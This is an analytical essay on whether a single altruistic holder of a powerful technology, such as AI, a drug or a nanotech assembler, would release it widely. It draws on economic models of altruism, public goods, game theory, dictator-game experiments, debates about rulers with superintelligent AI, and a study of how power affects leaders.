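# Would one altruistic holder of a powerful technology make it widely available?

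## The claim and what it assumes

At first, a powerful technology is often controlled by one firm, one state or a small group of laboratories, and what everyone else gets from it depends on what they decide. An optimistic argument is that at least one of those in control will care enough about other people to share it, and that one is enough because knowledge of how to make something does not run out when more people use it. On this argument, the technology will therefore reach everybody. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently made similar arguments, but the reasoning applies just as well to a drug or a new kind of engine.

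A *holder* is any person, firm or state that can use the technology and could pass it on. *Release* is an act that lets others use the technology without the holder's further consent, and a holder can rarely undo it. The technology is *widely available* when most people who want it can use it at an affordable price and expect to keep using it.

The claim has two versions. In the first, the technology has only one holder, an altruist, who would release it. In the second, there are ten holders, and one altruist is enough to make the technology widely available even if the other nine would rather keep it to themselves. Either version can be true while the other is false. If a sole holder decides against release, nobody else can release the technology, whereas ten holders give ten chances of finding a willing one. But the other nine might buy off, sue or threaten the altruist among them, and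 a sole holder faces no such pressure from fellow holders. More holders also means more chances of a dangerous one. *The value of moral diversity*, a Forethought essay on how many people should share power after a leap in AI, treats each extra powerholder as another chance of including somebody with excellent values, but also somebody who wants to destroy things.

Both versions claim that an altruist is sufficient, without claiming that one is necessary. In *Nanotech*, an undated forum post about "assemblers" (hypothetical machines that would build goods out of molecules), Hughes put his hope in competition. He thought that with enough rival owners, material that costs under 5 cents a pound to make would not go on selling for $10. If he was right, cheap goods could reach everyone even if none of the owners were altruists.

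### Five premises

For one altruist to be enough, five things have to be true.

1. Some holder is altruistic enough. A little goodwill may not do; the holder has to care about others by more than release would cost it.
2. That holder judges release to be good. An altruist who expects the technology to kill people will keep it back, and for altruistic reasons.
3. The holder can release the technology alone and can bear the cost. An engineer who knows half of a design cannot publish the other half.
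4. Other holders do not prevent the release, whether by force, by law or by making it too expensive.
5. The technology stays usable by those who receive it. A recipe is of little use to people who cannot buy the ingredients, or whose government later bans the product.

The fourth premise is unnecessary when the technology has only one holder. A government that lacks the technology but can forbid its release still matters, but the third premise covers that case.

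All five premises must hold for the same holder at the same time. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The 80% is made up, but the calculation shows why the first premise shouldn't be treated as the whole argument. A second altruistic holder would raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but by less if the same obstacle, such as a raw material shortage, would stop both.

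### The recipe, the licence and the pills

People use the word "sharing" for very different acts. Take a firm that alone knows how to make a certain drug.

The firm can release the recipe, which means publishing it and giving up any patent on it. From then on, every competent manufacturer can make the drug, even if the firm later changes its mind. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, part of a free economics textbook, defines a patent as a right of exclusive ownership over an invention for a set time, so publishing the recipe while keeping the patent would not count as release.

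The holder can instead license the recipe to a factory abroad. The contract lets the factory make the drug for a limited time, only for its own country, and in return for a royalty on each packet. This is *restricted access*: others use the technology, but on terms the holder can enforce or withdraw.

Or the firm can *share the proceeds* by giving away pills. Patients get better, but nobody outside the firm learns how to make anything.

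Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and *excludable* if people can be kept from using it. A good that is neither is a *public good*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a grain of rice as an example of a rival good, since Sally cannot eat it if Bob does, and a Bruckner symphony as an example of a non-rival one. The same entry distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from particular steam engines, which are rival and excludable, and the recipe and the pills differ in the same way.

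The recipe, though, is excludable for as long as the firm can keep it secret or enforce a patent. CORE Econ calls such goods excludable public goods, or "artificially scarce" ones, since one more user would cost nothing. So an altruist who releases a technology only has to stop excluding people from a good that already exists. That is a large part of why a single holder might be enough. But the result might not last, because people can be excluded again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that radio broadcasts used to be open to anyone with a receiver, until technology made it possible to shut out people who had not paid.

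The distinction matters because some of the best-known arguments are about sharing a technology's proceeds. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes about AI, argued that if AI makes its owners unimaginably rich and some of them are at least slightly altruistic, those owners would give up perhaps a millionth of their wealth to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a blog essay about Silicon Valley's fear of missing out on AI wealth, the reader's worst case is to own a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* calculates that if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they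 are today, and if it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough.

Someone could accept all of this and still expect Amodei to keep the technology and share only a small part of what it produces.

Hughes imagined that the first company to build an assembler might license it to other companies for $10 billion each plus 20% of their future profits, which would limit access to a very small group. Saige, who replied to him, would rather nanotechnology not exist at all than have one or two corporations control it while everyone else could only buy what it made.

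### How much altruism release takes

Altruism varies in degree. *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution* (Alger and Weibull, 2009) opens with a line from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 described a person for whom a neighbour's utility, compared with his own, "counts for a fraction". That fraction is the *altruistic weight*, *w*, which measures how much a holder values one unit of benefit to others relative to one unit to itself. A holder is purely selfish if *w* is 0 and impartial if *w* is 1. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) uses the same idea in a formula, in which each person tries to maximise his own payoff plus *r* times the sum of everyone else's. Here *r* corresponds to *w*, and a negative *r* represents spite.

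A rule for release follows directly. Let *B* be the expected net gain to others, meaning benefits minus harms, each weighted by its probability. Let *c* be the cost to the holder, including lost income and lost power. The holder prefers release to keeping the technology to itself if

*w* × *B* > *c*.

Suppose release would bring others an expected gain of 1,000 and the holder a loss of 50. The holder releases the technology only if *w*, the weight they give others' gains relative to their own, exceeds 50/1,000, or 0.05. This threshold is low enough that a holder can care far more about themselves than about others and still release the technology. A holder with a weight of 0.04 values the gain to others at 40 and keeps the technology, while one with a weight of 0.06 values it at 60 and releases it.

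The release rule has the same structure as Hamilton's rule in biology, with concern in place of kinship. Hamilton's rule, which Alger and Weibull set out, is that evolution favours helping a relative if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the relative's gain, *c* is the helper's loss and *r* is the degree of kinship. For siblings, *r* is one half, so the gain has to be more than twice the loss.

The 1,000 is an expected gain. It might combine a 90% chance of gaining 1,200 with a 10% chance of losing 800, since 1,080 − 80 = 1,000. If the chance of the loss rises to 60%, the expected gain falls to zero. Then no weight is high enough, and an impartial holder keeps the technology just as a selfish one would. The second premise is therefore separate from the first.

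*B* and *c* also have to be measured in units of benefit, not money, because a pound does more for whoever has fewer of them. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* has an invented student, Zoë, who would give up £4 for her flatmate to get £10 when each of them has £120. That looks like a weight of 0.4, and someone who always valued her flatmate's pounds at 40p would never give up a pound for her flatmate to get just one. Yet when Zoë wins £200 in a lottery, she gives her flatmate £60. She need not have grown fonder of her flatmate to do this. At £140 against £60, she is just willing to give up a pound for her flatmate to get one.

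The same reasoning suggests that the very rich are more likely to release the technology, because giving up an enormous sum may be a small sacrifice for them. But giving up power may still be a large one. Saige expected that a company with nanotechnology would need money much less but would still keep the technology from others for the sake of power.

The rule compares releasing the technology with doing nothing for anyone, but a holder usually has other options. Sharing what a technology makes, for example, takes much less altruism than sharing the technology itself. Suppose the drug firm could give away pills, bringing others a gain of 900 at a cost to itself of 10. Publishing the recipe still brings them 1,000 and costs the firm 50. Moving from pills to recipe therefore adds 100 for others and 40 in cost, so the firm will do it only if *w* exceeds 0.4, eight times the original threshold.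 A firm with a weight of 0.2 easily passes the original test but would still give away pills and keep the recipe.

### When other holders can respond

The Zoë example involves one person making a choice, and CORE Econ says it "is not a game". In economics, a game is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it, since the person, unlike the rock, may try to get out of the way.

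A sole holder mostly faces an ordinary decision problem. It has to predict what people will do with the technology, but there is no other holder whose decision depends on its own. Several holders would be in a game, because each one's decision would depend on what it expected the others to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example. Bob and Sally would each get a benefit worth 100 from a radio station that costs 150 to build. If both contribute, they split the cost. If only one does, that person pays all of it and the other listens for free. Each cell of the table gives their *payoffs*, numbers for how good the outcome is for each of them, with Bob's first.

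| | Sally contributes | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bob contributes | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| Bob does not | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Bob is better off not contributing whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally. So neither pays and there is no station, although each would prefer that they both pay. This result is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither has a reason to act differently given what the other is doing.

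If Bob is an altruist with a weight of 0.6 and Sally remains selfish, she still will not pay. But Bob now values paying alone at −50 + 0.6 × 100 = 10, which is more than zero. In the new equilibrium, Bob pays for everything and the station goes on the air. One altruist is enough here, and the weight he needs is again his cost divided by the other person's gain, 50/100, or 0.5.

Milchtaich shows that more altruism can leave people worse off when each person's best act depends on what the others do. In some such games, two people who care mildly about each other both end up worse off than two selfish people would. This requires an unstable equilibrium, roughly one in which a small shift by everyone gives each player a reason to shift further. Where the equilibrium is stable, a gradual rise in altruism leaves the players better off or changes nothing.

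Altruism can also make people rely on each other. Alger and Weibull model two siblings who first choose how hard to work and then share what they earn. When the siblings are moderately altruistic toward each other, both work less than selfish siblings would, partly because each can count on the other's help. So applying the release rule to each holder separately does not fully predict what a group of them will do.

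Bob and Sally also choose only once, whereas firms and states deal with one another for years. In a *repeated game*, where the same players face the same kind of choice repeatedly, what one player does now can affect how the others treat it later. As Alger and Weibull note, even selfish people may then cooperate. A holder with a weight of zero might share a technology because it expects favours in return. But the holders might equally well cooperate to keep everyone else out, and punish any holder that shares the technology more widely. For the altruist, that punishment is part of *c*. If the others can add 500 to *c*, the weight the altruist needs in the first worked example rises from 0.05 to 0.55.

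## The argument that one altruist is enough

People who think one altruist is enough usually expect the holders to be so rich that any of them could save everyone else with, say, a millionth of their fortune. A holder that rich would need to care very little about others to help them, so these people expect the necessary altruistic weight to be far below the 0.05 in the first worked example.

That millionth comes from the comment on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post. The comment sets out the argument in four steps. It was a reply to someone who called the promise of sharing AI's benefits a distraction from a seizure of power. The commenter had heard the argument and wasn't sure about it.

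1. AI will create wealth on a scale nobody has seen before.
2. "More than zero people are more than zero altruistic."
3. Some of those people will end up with a considerable part of the new wealth and power.
4. They will give up a little of it rather than watch the largest humanitarian catastrophe in history.

Hardly anyone would dispute the second step. The third is a guess about who will win, and the commenter says only that it "might not be a stretch". It doesn't require someone very altruistic, though, because wealth can make up for weak altruism. If preventing the catastrophe costs $1 trillion, a very generous person with $2 trillion could pay for it with half their wealth, and a barely generous one with a million trillion could do so with a millionth.

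The commenter imagined altruists setting up sanctuaries for everyone else. Another participant asked why all the poor would end up there rather than under somebody worse. If ten holders each rule a tenth of the world's population and keep the other holders out, one altruist can protect only a tenth of humanity, however rich he is.

One version of the argument relies mainly on time. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one* criticises this version, which it attributes to a writer named Seth. By its account, Seth imagines a ruler with an all-powerful AI and a small, constant chance each day of asking it for a good future. If that chance is 0.1% a day, the ruler has a 97% chance of asking within ten years. But according to the paper, the ruler could just as easily ask for something else first, such as a change to his own mind that leaves him with no interest in the good future. If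 the chance of that is 0.9% a day, the good request comes first only about one time in ten. Both percentages are invented, but the example shows that a small amount of goodwill is enough only if it lasts until the ruler makes the good request.

Forethought gives a different reason why one altruist among many may be enough. In its model, most of the others don't want what he wants. The model divides powerholders into three types. "Easygoers" want resources close to home, "bodhisattvas" want to use most of what they have to do the most good, and "rivals" want the same distant galaxies as the bodhisattvas for some incompatible purpose. After an auction, the bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant resources, and the world achieves *B*/(*R* + *B*) of the possible value, where *B* is the number of bodhisattvas and *R* the number of rivals. One bodhisattva among nine easygoers achieves 100%. Replacing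 one easygoer with a rival cuts that to 50%, and replacing all nine cuts it to 10%. This altruist has to be far more committed than the one in the LessWrong comment, who gives up only a millionth.

### How much growth the gift needs

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used a similar argument in a January 2026 essay on moon ownership. He wanted to reassure well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" if they didn't get rich before AI took over all work. He thought that only a "tiny shoreline" of futures, between human extinction and plenty for everyone, would have a few oligarchs owning everything. He told readers that they would be fine even then, because a donor like Amodei would leave them with at least a moon.

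Many readers objected to the Amodei example, so the later Astral Codex Ten post, which has the 1% and 0.0001% figures, explained the reasoning behind it. One per cent of an economy a hundred times larger would equal all of today's economy, so it could in principle give everyone what they have now. Anyone with $25,000 in the stock market wouldn't need the gift, since hundredfold growth would turn that investment into $2.5 million.

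Alexander expects people to redistribute 1% of wealth, noting that Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. The comparison is a little loose because it sets a share of wealth against shares of income. If a country's wealth is five times its yearly income, giving away 1% of the wealth each year takes 5% of income, which is more than Americans give to charity but much less than their government redistributes. At hundredfold growth, then, his conclusion may depend on taxes, and collecting taxes doesn't require an altruistic holder. At millionfold growth, charity alone could easily be enough.

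He also makes an exception for people in the first industries that AI disrupts, who might run out of money before the growth arrives. He considers coups by AI executives and rule by a few serious dangers, but thinks they threaten democracy and freedom more than readers' standard of living.

Astral Codex Ten's earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, replied to Rudolf Laine, a blogger who feared that AI would make today's inequality permanent. Laine accepted that everyone might still live comfortably, and his calculation uses a more demanding target than Alexander's. He supposed that only the United States gets rich from AI and that its government does nothing for the rest of the world. He calculated that if American billionaires spent 1% of their wealth on people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1% came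 to $500,000 for every person on Earth.

The calculation can be redone in one line:

growth needed = (number of people × grant per person) ÷ (share given × starting wealth)

Eight billion grants of $500,000 come to $4,000 trillion. If that is 1% of the billionaires' wealth, they must own $400,000 trillion. Dividing by 70,000 gives about $5.7 trillion, the starting wealth that Laine's figures imply. In the table, the grant and the starting wealth stay the same while the share given changes. The last two columns show how long the growth would take at two speeds.

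| Share of wealth given | Growth needed | Doublings | If wealth doubles every three months | If wealth grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,000-fold | 13 | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1% | 70,000-fold | 16 | 4 years | 377 years |
| 0.01% | 7 million-fold | 23 | 6 years | 533 years |
| 0.0001% | 700 million-fold | 29 | 7 years | 689 years |

Generosity makes little difference to the waiting time. Billionaires who give 10% instead of 0.0001% are 100,000 times as generous, but at the faster speed they reach the target only about four years sooner. Cutting the grant from $500,000 to $50,000 saves a little over three doublings, the same as giving ten times as much. The speed of growth matters far more. Laine had in mind an economy that doubles within months, and he warned that with a slower AI boom, even material comfort could be in doubt.

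The 0.01% row is close to what a single altruist might give. If a thousand billionaires are equally rich and one of them gives away a tenth of his fortune, the gift is 0.01% of their total wealth. With growth as fast as Laine's, even that is enough within six years.

Laine measured the billionaires' wealth by the necessities it could buy. If their shares rise 70,000-fold while the price of a home rises just as much, $500,000 will buy very little. Growth helps the recipients only if it also makes food, housing and medicine plentiful.

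Without that growth, the gift is far from tiny. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) points out that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men are together worth over $1 trillion. A millionth of $1 trillion is $1 million, or about an eighth of a cent for each of the 800 million. One per cent would give each of them a single payment of $12.50. Giving them all an extra dollar a day would cost $292 billion a year and use up the trillion in less than three and a half years.

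### Why the argument is strong

Keeping a person alive and healthy costs about the same whether the richest person in the world has a billion dollars or a quadrillion, so a richer giver can pay for it with a smaller share of their fortune.

If each doubling of a fortune is worth the same to its owner, going from $1 billion to $2 billion matters as much as going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. On that assumption, an owner who gives away $1 billion out of $10 billion loses 0.15 of a doubling. An owner who gives the same amount out of $10 trillion loses 0.00014 of a doubling, about a thousand times less. The recipients get $1 billion in both cases, so the altruistic weight the gift requires is also about a thousand times lower. If it was 0.5 for the smaller fortune, it is about 0.0005 for the larger one.

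A billionaire who is too selfish to give today might give a great deal after enough growth, as Zoë did after her lottery win. Whether people actually give when it takes little sacrifice is a separate question, since some rich people have kept their pledges and others have broken them. No amount of growth would lead a holder to give if they place no weight on other people's welfare or enjoy seeing others suffer.

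The assumption about doublings also fails for some people. A rival in Forethought's scenario who wants to fill distant galaxies with something might value the last billion dollars as much as the first. Giving away $1 billion would then be as great a loss to him when he has a quadrillion dollars as when he has ten billion.

### Would the rich hoard long life?

Since the early 2000s, advocates of research into ageing have been answering a similar worry, that treatments to keep people young could let the rich live for centuries while everyone else dies at the usual age.

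Two articles on longevity treatments give reasons to expect wide access that don't depend on an altruistic holder. *Will Increased Lifespans Be Only for the Rich?*, an answer on the website Lifespan.io, argues that prices fall as a technology matures and that rich early buyers help to cover the cost of development. Its example is metformin, a diabetes drug that cost $1.24 a tablet in 2002 and 31 cents in 2013. It also argues that governments would pay for treatment because people who stay healthy can go on working and need less medical care and fewer years of pension. Fight Aging!'s *Are Longevity Assurance Therapies only for the Wealthy?* (2016), which contains part of the same text, also predicts huge economies of scale once everyone over 40 is a customer.

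Jeff Bezos, Sam Altman and other very rich people have invested in longevity start-ups. A supporter of the SENS Research Foundation, a charity that works on repairing the damage of ageing, asked whether these investors might keep the treatments for themselves. The foundation's *SENSible Question* answers that doing so would ruin their investment, because investors want as many customers as possible. The early backers of iPhones and electric cars didn't stockpile those either.

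The foundation mentions altruism, but only as additional support. Donors including Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, have funded its research without getting any ownership of the results. A group of technology investors also gave money to expand a dog trial of rapamycin, a possible anti-ageing drug. Rapamycin is generic, so no company can monopolise it, however well the trial goes. Of everything in the foundation's reply, this comes closest to release, since the donors are paying for knowledge that any manufacturer could use. Most donations to research don't determine who will be able to afford the eventual treatment.

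The appeal to sales has a weakness too. Suppose a million people would pay $1 million each for a treatment, another billion would pay at most $500, and a dose costs nothing to make. A sole seller who has to charge everyone the same price earns $1 trillion by serving only the million. At $500, which everyone would pay, it earns about $500 billion. Competition could bring the price down, and a seller who can charge less in poorer countries might serve both groups. Otherwise, a seller interested only in money leaves a billion people out. An altruistic seller might accept the lower revenue.

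AI also weakens the case for public payment. Lifespan.io expects governments to pay partly because healthy people are productive. Laine argues that states treat people well partly because they need them as workers, and that AI able to do all the work would remove this incentive. AI might therefore make governments less willing to pay, even as it makes its holders rich enough to give with little sacrifice, and more would then depend on the altruist.

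### Sharing the goods without the machine

Laine's billionaires, like Alexander's moon-giving donor, share the proceeds but keep the technology. One person who replied to the LessWrong comment found all four steps plausible, but thought they would more likely lead to Earth becoming a nature reserve for humans than to the stars being shared fairly.

OpenAI's early plans, as Alexander described them, had the same limit. The company capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and assigned any further profits to a nonprofit. He thought the plan was plausibly to pay most of those further profits out as a universal basic income. The company could have sent everybody a cheque and still kept control of its AI. He observed in the same essay that it is always in an AI company's interest to tell its AI to obey the company.

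The argument from wealth doesn't apply to the technology itself, because the cost of release can grow with the fortune. Suppose release lets in competitors who halve the holder's fortune. If each doubling is worth the same to the holder, the holder loses the value of one doubling, whether the fortune is $10 billion or $10 quadrillion. Giving away a millionth of the fortune loses about 0.0000014 of that value, so release is a roughly 700,000 times larger loss to the holder than the gift.

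Money may stop mattering beyond a certain point, so a holder with $10 quadrillion might not miss half of it. But the holder might still want to keep the power, as Saige expected of a company with nanotechnology.

The gift also wouldn't address Laine's main fear, which was a static society in which people without capital could no longer change anything. A grant of $500,000 would keep them comfortable, but it would not change who controls the AI, and they would depend on the giver for anything more.

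Some older writers on nanotechnology did consider spreading the machine itself. Hanson (1996), in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, summarised a hope among other writers on a mailing list. They imagined a device smaller than a house that could copy almost any object, including itself, in less than a year, using material from an acre of land. The copies would make more copies until almost everyone who owned an acre had one.

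Hanson allowed a hundred rounds of copying to supply everyone, but without any obstacles, doubling would turn one device into more than eight billion after 33 rounds. At one round a year, an altruist who gave away a single device could in principle supply the world in about 33 years, and wouldn't need to be rich. The arguments about charity offer no support this strong for the claim that one altruist is enough.

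Hanson doubted that all the necessary conditions would hold. Makers might design the devices to destroy themselves when someone tried to scan them, and governments might punish illegal copying harshly. Free designs might be much worse than private ones. Many people might own no land, or have to spend much of what their device produced on taxes and defence.

The argument also depends on someone building the first machine. In a 2000 exchange on another nanotechnology question, John Clark suggested that people would pay for machines that make free goods for the same reason they already give hundreds of billions of dollars to charity. Broderick (2000), in *The economics of transition to nanotech*, took this to mean free street-corner machines for food and clothing, and thought they might be needed only briefly before everyone owned a machine. But he expected the first desktop model to cost an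 enormous amount. He compared relying on donors to predicting in 1880 that philanthropists and hobbyists would design, build and distribute the first cars, though he admitted that, for all he knew, they had done so. Once someone has built the machine, he asked, "where's your future profit?" Investors who expect the owner to give the machine away have little reason to fund it, so an altruist who announces his plans may never get one.

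Other writers think people should get a powerful technology's products but not the technology itself. In *Nanotech Development*, Bradbury (2002) writes that he once wanted his own assembler, until he thought about how many other people he wouldn't trust with one. He decided that people instead need cheap access to what assemblers make. He proposed that government institutions run the assemblers and distribute the goods, or that people own tamper-proof assemblers that build only certified products. The second option would be restricted access. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes a similar case about AI far more capable than people, arguing that any additional controller might be the one vicious enough to use it for extreme destruction.

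## Whether any holder will be altruistic enough

Suppose each holder has the same chance, *a*, of being altruistic enough to release the technology. Suppose also that the holders are independent, so that knowing one holder's character gives no clue to another's. The chance that all *n* of them fall short is (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one is altruistic enough is therefore

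1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

If *a* is 0.05, this comes to 5% for a sole holder, 23% for five holders and 92% for fifty.

A holder needs more than a little altruism to count towards *a*. The altruistic weight required for release varies with the technology, so the same people can have a different *a* for each one. In the drug example, the required weight rose from 0.05 to 0.4 when the firm could give away pills instead of releasing the recipe. If 60% of holders have a weight above 0.05 but only 5% have one above 0.4, the option of giving away pills cuts a sole holder's chance of releasing the recipe from 60% to 5%.

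Independence is also a strong assumption. Fifty AI companies might share investors, hire from the same few universities and answer to the same government. If there is a 50% chance that the route to becoming a holder screens out every altruist, the chance that at least one of fifty holders is altruistic falls to 46%. More holders would barely help, since that chance can't exceed 50%.

A milder possibility is that altruists are only a third as likely as other people to become holders. If 5% of the candidates are altruists, about 1.7% of the holders will be. The table compares the three cases using invented percentages.

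| Number of holders | Independent, 5% altruists | 50% chance that no altruist gets in | Altruists a third as likely to get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 11% | 8% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% | 58% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 50% | over 99.9% |

With enough holders, a handicap stops mattering. A barrier that keeps out every altruist matters just as much with 500 holders as with 50.

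### Who gets to be a holder

People who control a powerful technology have usually beaten others to it. That competition may favour ruthless people, who will skip safety tests or break a promise to arrive first. It may also deter altruists who think a race is dangerous. One participant in the LessWrong discussion worried that altruists who refused to copy their rivals' tactics would already have lost. Existing holders may also choose who joins them.

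Seth Herd, a writer who is guardedly optimistic about a single ruler with an all-powerful AI, accepts part of this. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are overrepresented in positions of power. He also thinks that ruthlessness often fails, because people gain power by winning supporters, and supporters want someone they can trust. He expects the powerful to be modestly worse than average. These are guesses. A founder can also deserve the trust of investors and staff while keeping the technology from everyone else.

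Selection against altruists may continue after people become holders. A writer who goes by cousin_it, Herd's opponent in a 2026 debate, argues that if several rulers with powerful AI compete, the winners will be those who care least about ordinary people, because helping people uses up resources. Suppose an altruist's company grows 20% a year because it gives some of its income away, while a selfish rival's grows 25%. If the companies start at the same size, the rival's will be 3.4 times as large after thirty years.

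This is a serious problem for an altruist who plans to share the proceeds over many years. It matters less for one who plans to release the technology, because that requires having it, not a large fortune. An altruist who falls behind can still publish instructions for making the technology, as long as they are still worth having and nobody has bought the company.

### How generous people are to strangers

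Economists study generosity with the *dictator game*. An experimenter gives one player some money, perhaps $10, and that player decides how much to pass to another player, who has no say. In 2011, Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, the dictators gave about 28% of the money. More than a third gave nothing, and roughly one in twenty gave everything.

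The third of players who gave nothing may still be altruistic enough to release a technology, because giving in the game takes much more altruism. Each dollar given brings the other player only a dollar, and $10 is too little to change how much either player needs money. By the release rule, then, a player should give only if their weight is at least 1. Somebody with a weight of 0.9 would keep all $10, yet would gladly release a technology that brought others twenty times what the holder lost by releasing it.

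A player with a weight above 1 should hand over everything, but few did. Many of those who gave may have been following a rule about fairness, or trying not to look mean, without weighing the other person's gain at all. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to check Engel's study, lists a 2014 re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann that supports this. It confirmed most of Engel's results but found that people give significantly less when they can also take money from the other player, where Engel had found no significant effect. A player who valued the other's dollars at a fixed rate would have no reason to give less just because taking had become possible.

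People also give about half as much when even the experimenter can't tell who gave what. This could favour release, because the whole world would know who had released an important technology. A holder who cares little about strangers might still enjoy being famous for the release, which would lower *c*.

### Where altruism stops

People give much more when they know something about the recipient. In the dictator game, one player, the "dictator", decides how much of a sum of money to give another. When Charness and Gneezy told dictators the recipient's family name, the average gift rose from 18% to 27%. When Bohnet and Frey let dictators see the recipients and learn something about them, the average gift was 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave more than half. The holder of a powerful technology will never meet most of the people who would gain from its release, and so may be less generous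 to them.

A holder can therefore have several altruistic weights. Suppose she gives her compatriots a weight of 0.5 and foreigners a weight of 0.01. If she releases the technology, her compatriots would gain 200, foreigners would gain 800, and she would lose 50. She values the others' gains at 0.5 × 200 + 0.01 × 800 = 108, which is more than her loss, so she prefers release to doing nothing.

But suppose she can also license the technology to factories at home, under terms that forbid exports. This brings her compatriots the same 200 and costs her only 10. Full release would cost her another 40 and add a gain to foreigners that she values at 8. So she chooses the licence, and most of the world goes without the technology, although she cares a great deal about other people.

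cousin_it gives the example of King Leopold II, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Caring a little about everyone is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the holder may have easier ways to help the people they care about most. cousin_it thinks a ruler with advanced AI might not even favour existing people, and could create new creatures he liked better, or keep some of us and discard the rest.

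An altruistic holder may also have a harmful idea of what is good for others. He might try to convert gay people or produce a "New Soviet Man", and think he was helping. Even if he gave others' welfare a weight of 1, he could still refuse to release a technology that would let people resist him.

### What power does to people

Herd and cousin_it disagree most about whether power makes people worse. They exchanged drafts about ten times over a month before publishing their debate, and neither persuaded the other.

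According to cousin_it, people have usually been worse off under rulers with more absolute and less accountable power. A ruler whose AI does all the work would have no need to exploit people as King Leopold II did in the Congo, but might still harm them. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and that didn't protect them.

Herd replies that greed drove both cases. Leopold wanted rubber and the settlers wanted land, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could have all he wanted without taking anything from anyone. Herd makes a similar point about Russian nobles in the last period of serfdom, who he says were mostly selfish and seldom sadistic. Lighter dues would have cost them fairly little, but still more than they were willing to pay. In terms of the release rule, he thinks the nobles gave the serfs' welfare a small positive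 weight and would have acted on it if they had to give up little enough. Herd says that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models, so the example illustrates his view more than it supports it.

Herd also blames fear. Most monarchs who lost their thrones risked death and torture for themselves and their families, and people under that kind of threat behave badly. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have this fear. Herd expects that such a ruler would listen to criticism and come to care more about others over decades or centuries, which he sums up as "secure power purifies". He gives a 90–99% chance that a single person with secure control of a superintelligence would bring about a good or very good future. He stresses that he is very unsure, and that evidence from psychology supports him only indirectly, since nobody has ever held this kind of power.

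One commenter objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve themselves because something in their lives feels wrong, and a ruler with endless entertainment might never feel the need. The commenter compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces only the difficulties he requests.

A view between Herd's and cousin_it's is that power leaves a ruler's values intact but ruins his information, because subordinates tell him what he wants to hear. Herd gives the example of a regional party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that he would triple meat production, and then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. On this view, a powerful altruist remains an altruist but may badly misjudge what release would do. That would cast doubt on the second premise, that the holder judges release to be good, and not the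 first.

Herd thinks an honest AI adviser would solve the problem, but cousin_it replies that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want a "yes-man AI" too. Herd answers that a ruler would have to ask the AI for flattery, and would remember asking. He admits, though, that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, which might lead a ruler to ask for flattery anyway.

Having plenty might also make people less grasping, even without moral growth. One participant in the LessWrong discussion cited Norway, which earned a fortune from oil without becoming much more authoritarian. They conceded that this was a single case and that oil was far from all of Norway's economy. Norway was also a democracy before it found the oil, so its voters could already demand a share.

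Even if Herd is right, his argument supports sharing the proceeds much better than it supports release. The ruler he describes becomes kind because nobody can threaten him, and releasing the technology might let others threaten him. Herd would rather have very few people control an AI capable of seizing power.

His argument also complicates the formula at the start of this section. Having more holders gives more chances of finding an altruist, but it also creates rivalry, which Herd thinks makes people worse. Suppose a secure sole holder has a 60% chance of being altruistic enough, while each of ten competing holders has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of the ten is altruistic enough is then only 40%, lower than the sole holder's. If each competitor had a 10% chance, it would be 65%, slightly higher than the sole holder's.

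### An experiment with real power

It is hard to tell from history whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random. In their first study, 162 business students in Switzerland became leaders and decided how to pay their followers, who were anonymous but in the same room.

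A leader with one follower could leave the payments as they were, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the follower lost 60. The researchers called the last choice antisocial because it made the group poorer overall. They gave some leaders more power by assigning them three followers instead of one, adding a fourth option in which the leader gained 150 points and the followers lost 180 in total, or both.

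Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of making an antisocial choice. The chance was about 60% for leaders with either more followers or more options, and 78% for leaders with both.

The second study tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked what a responsible leader should do, and about 3% of the students picked the antisocial option. Then 168 of the students played as leaders for fifteen rounds. Of these, 72 chosen at random received two more followers after the fifth round and the very antisocial option after the tenth. Among the leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power.

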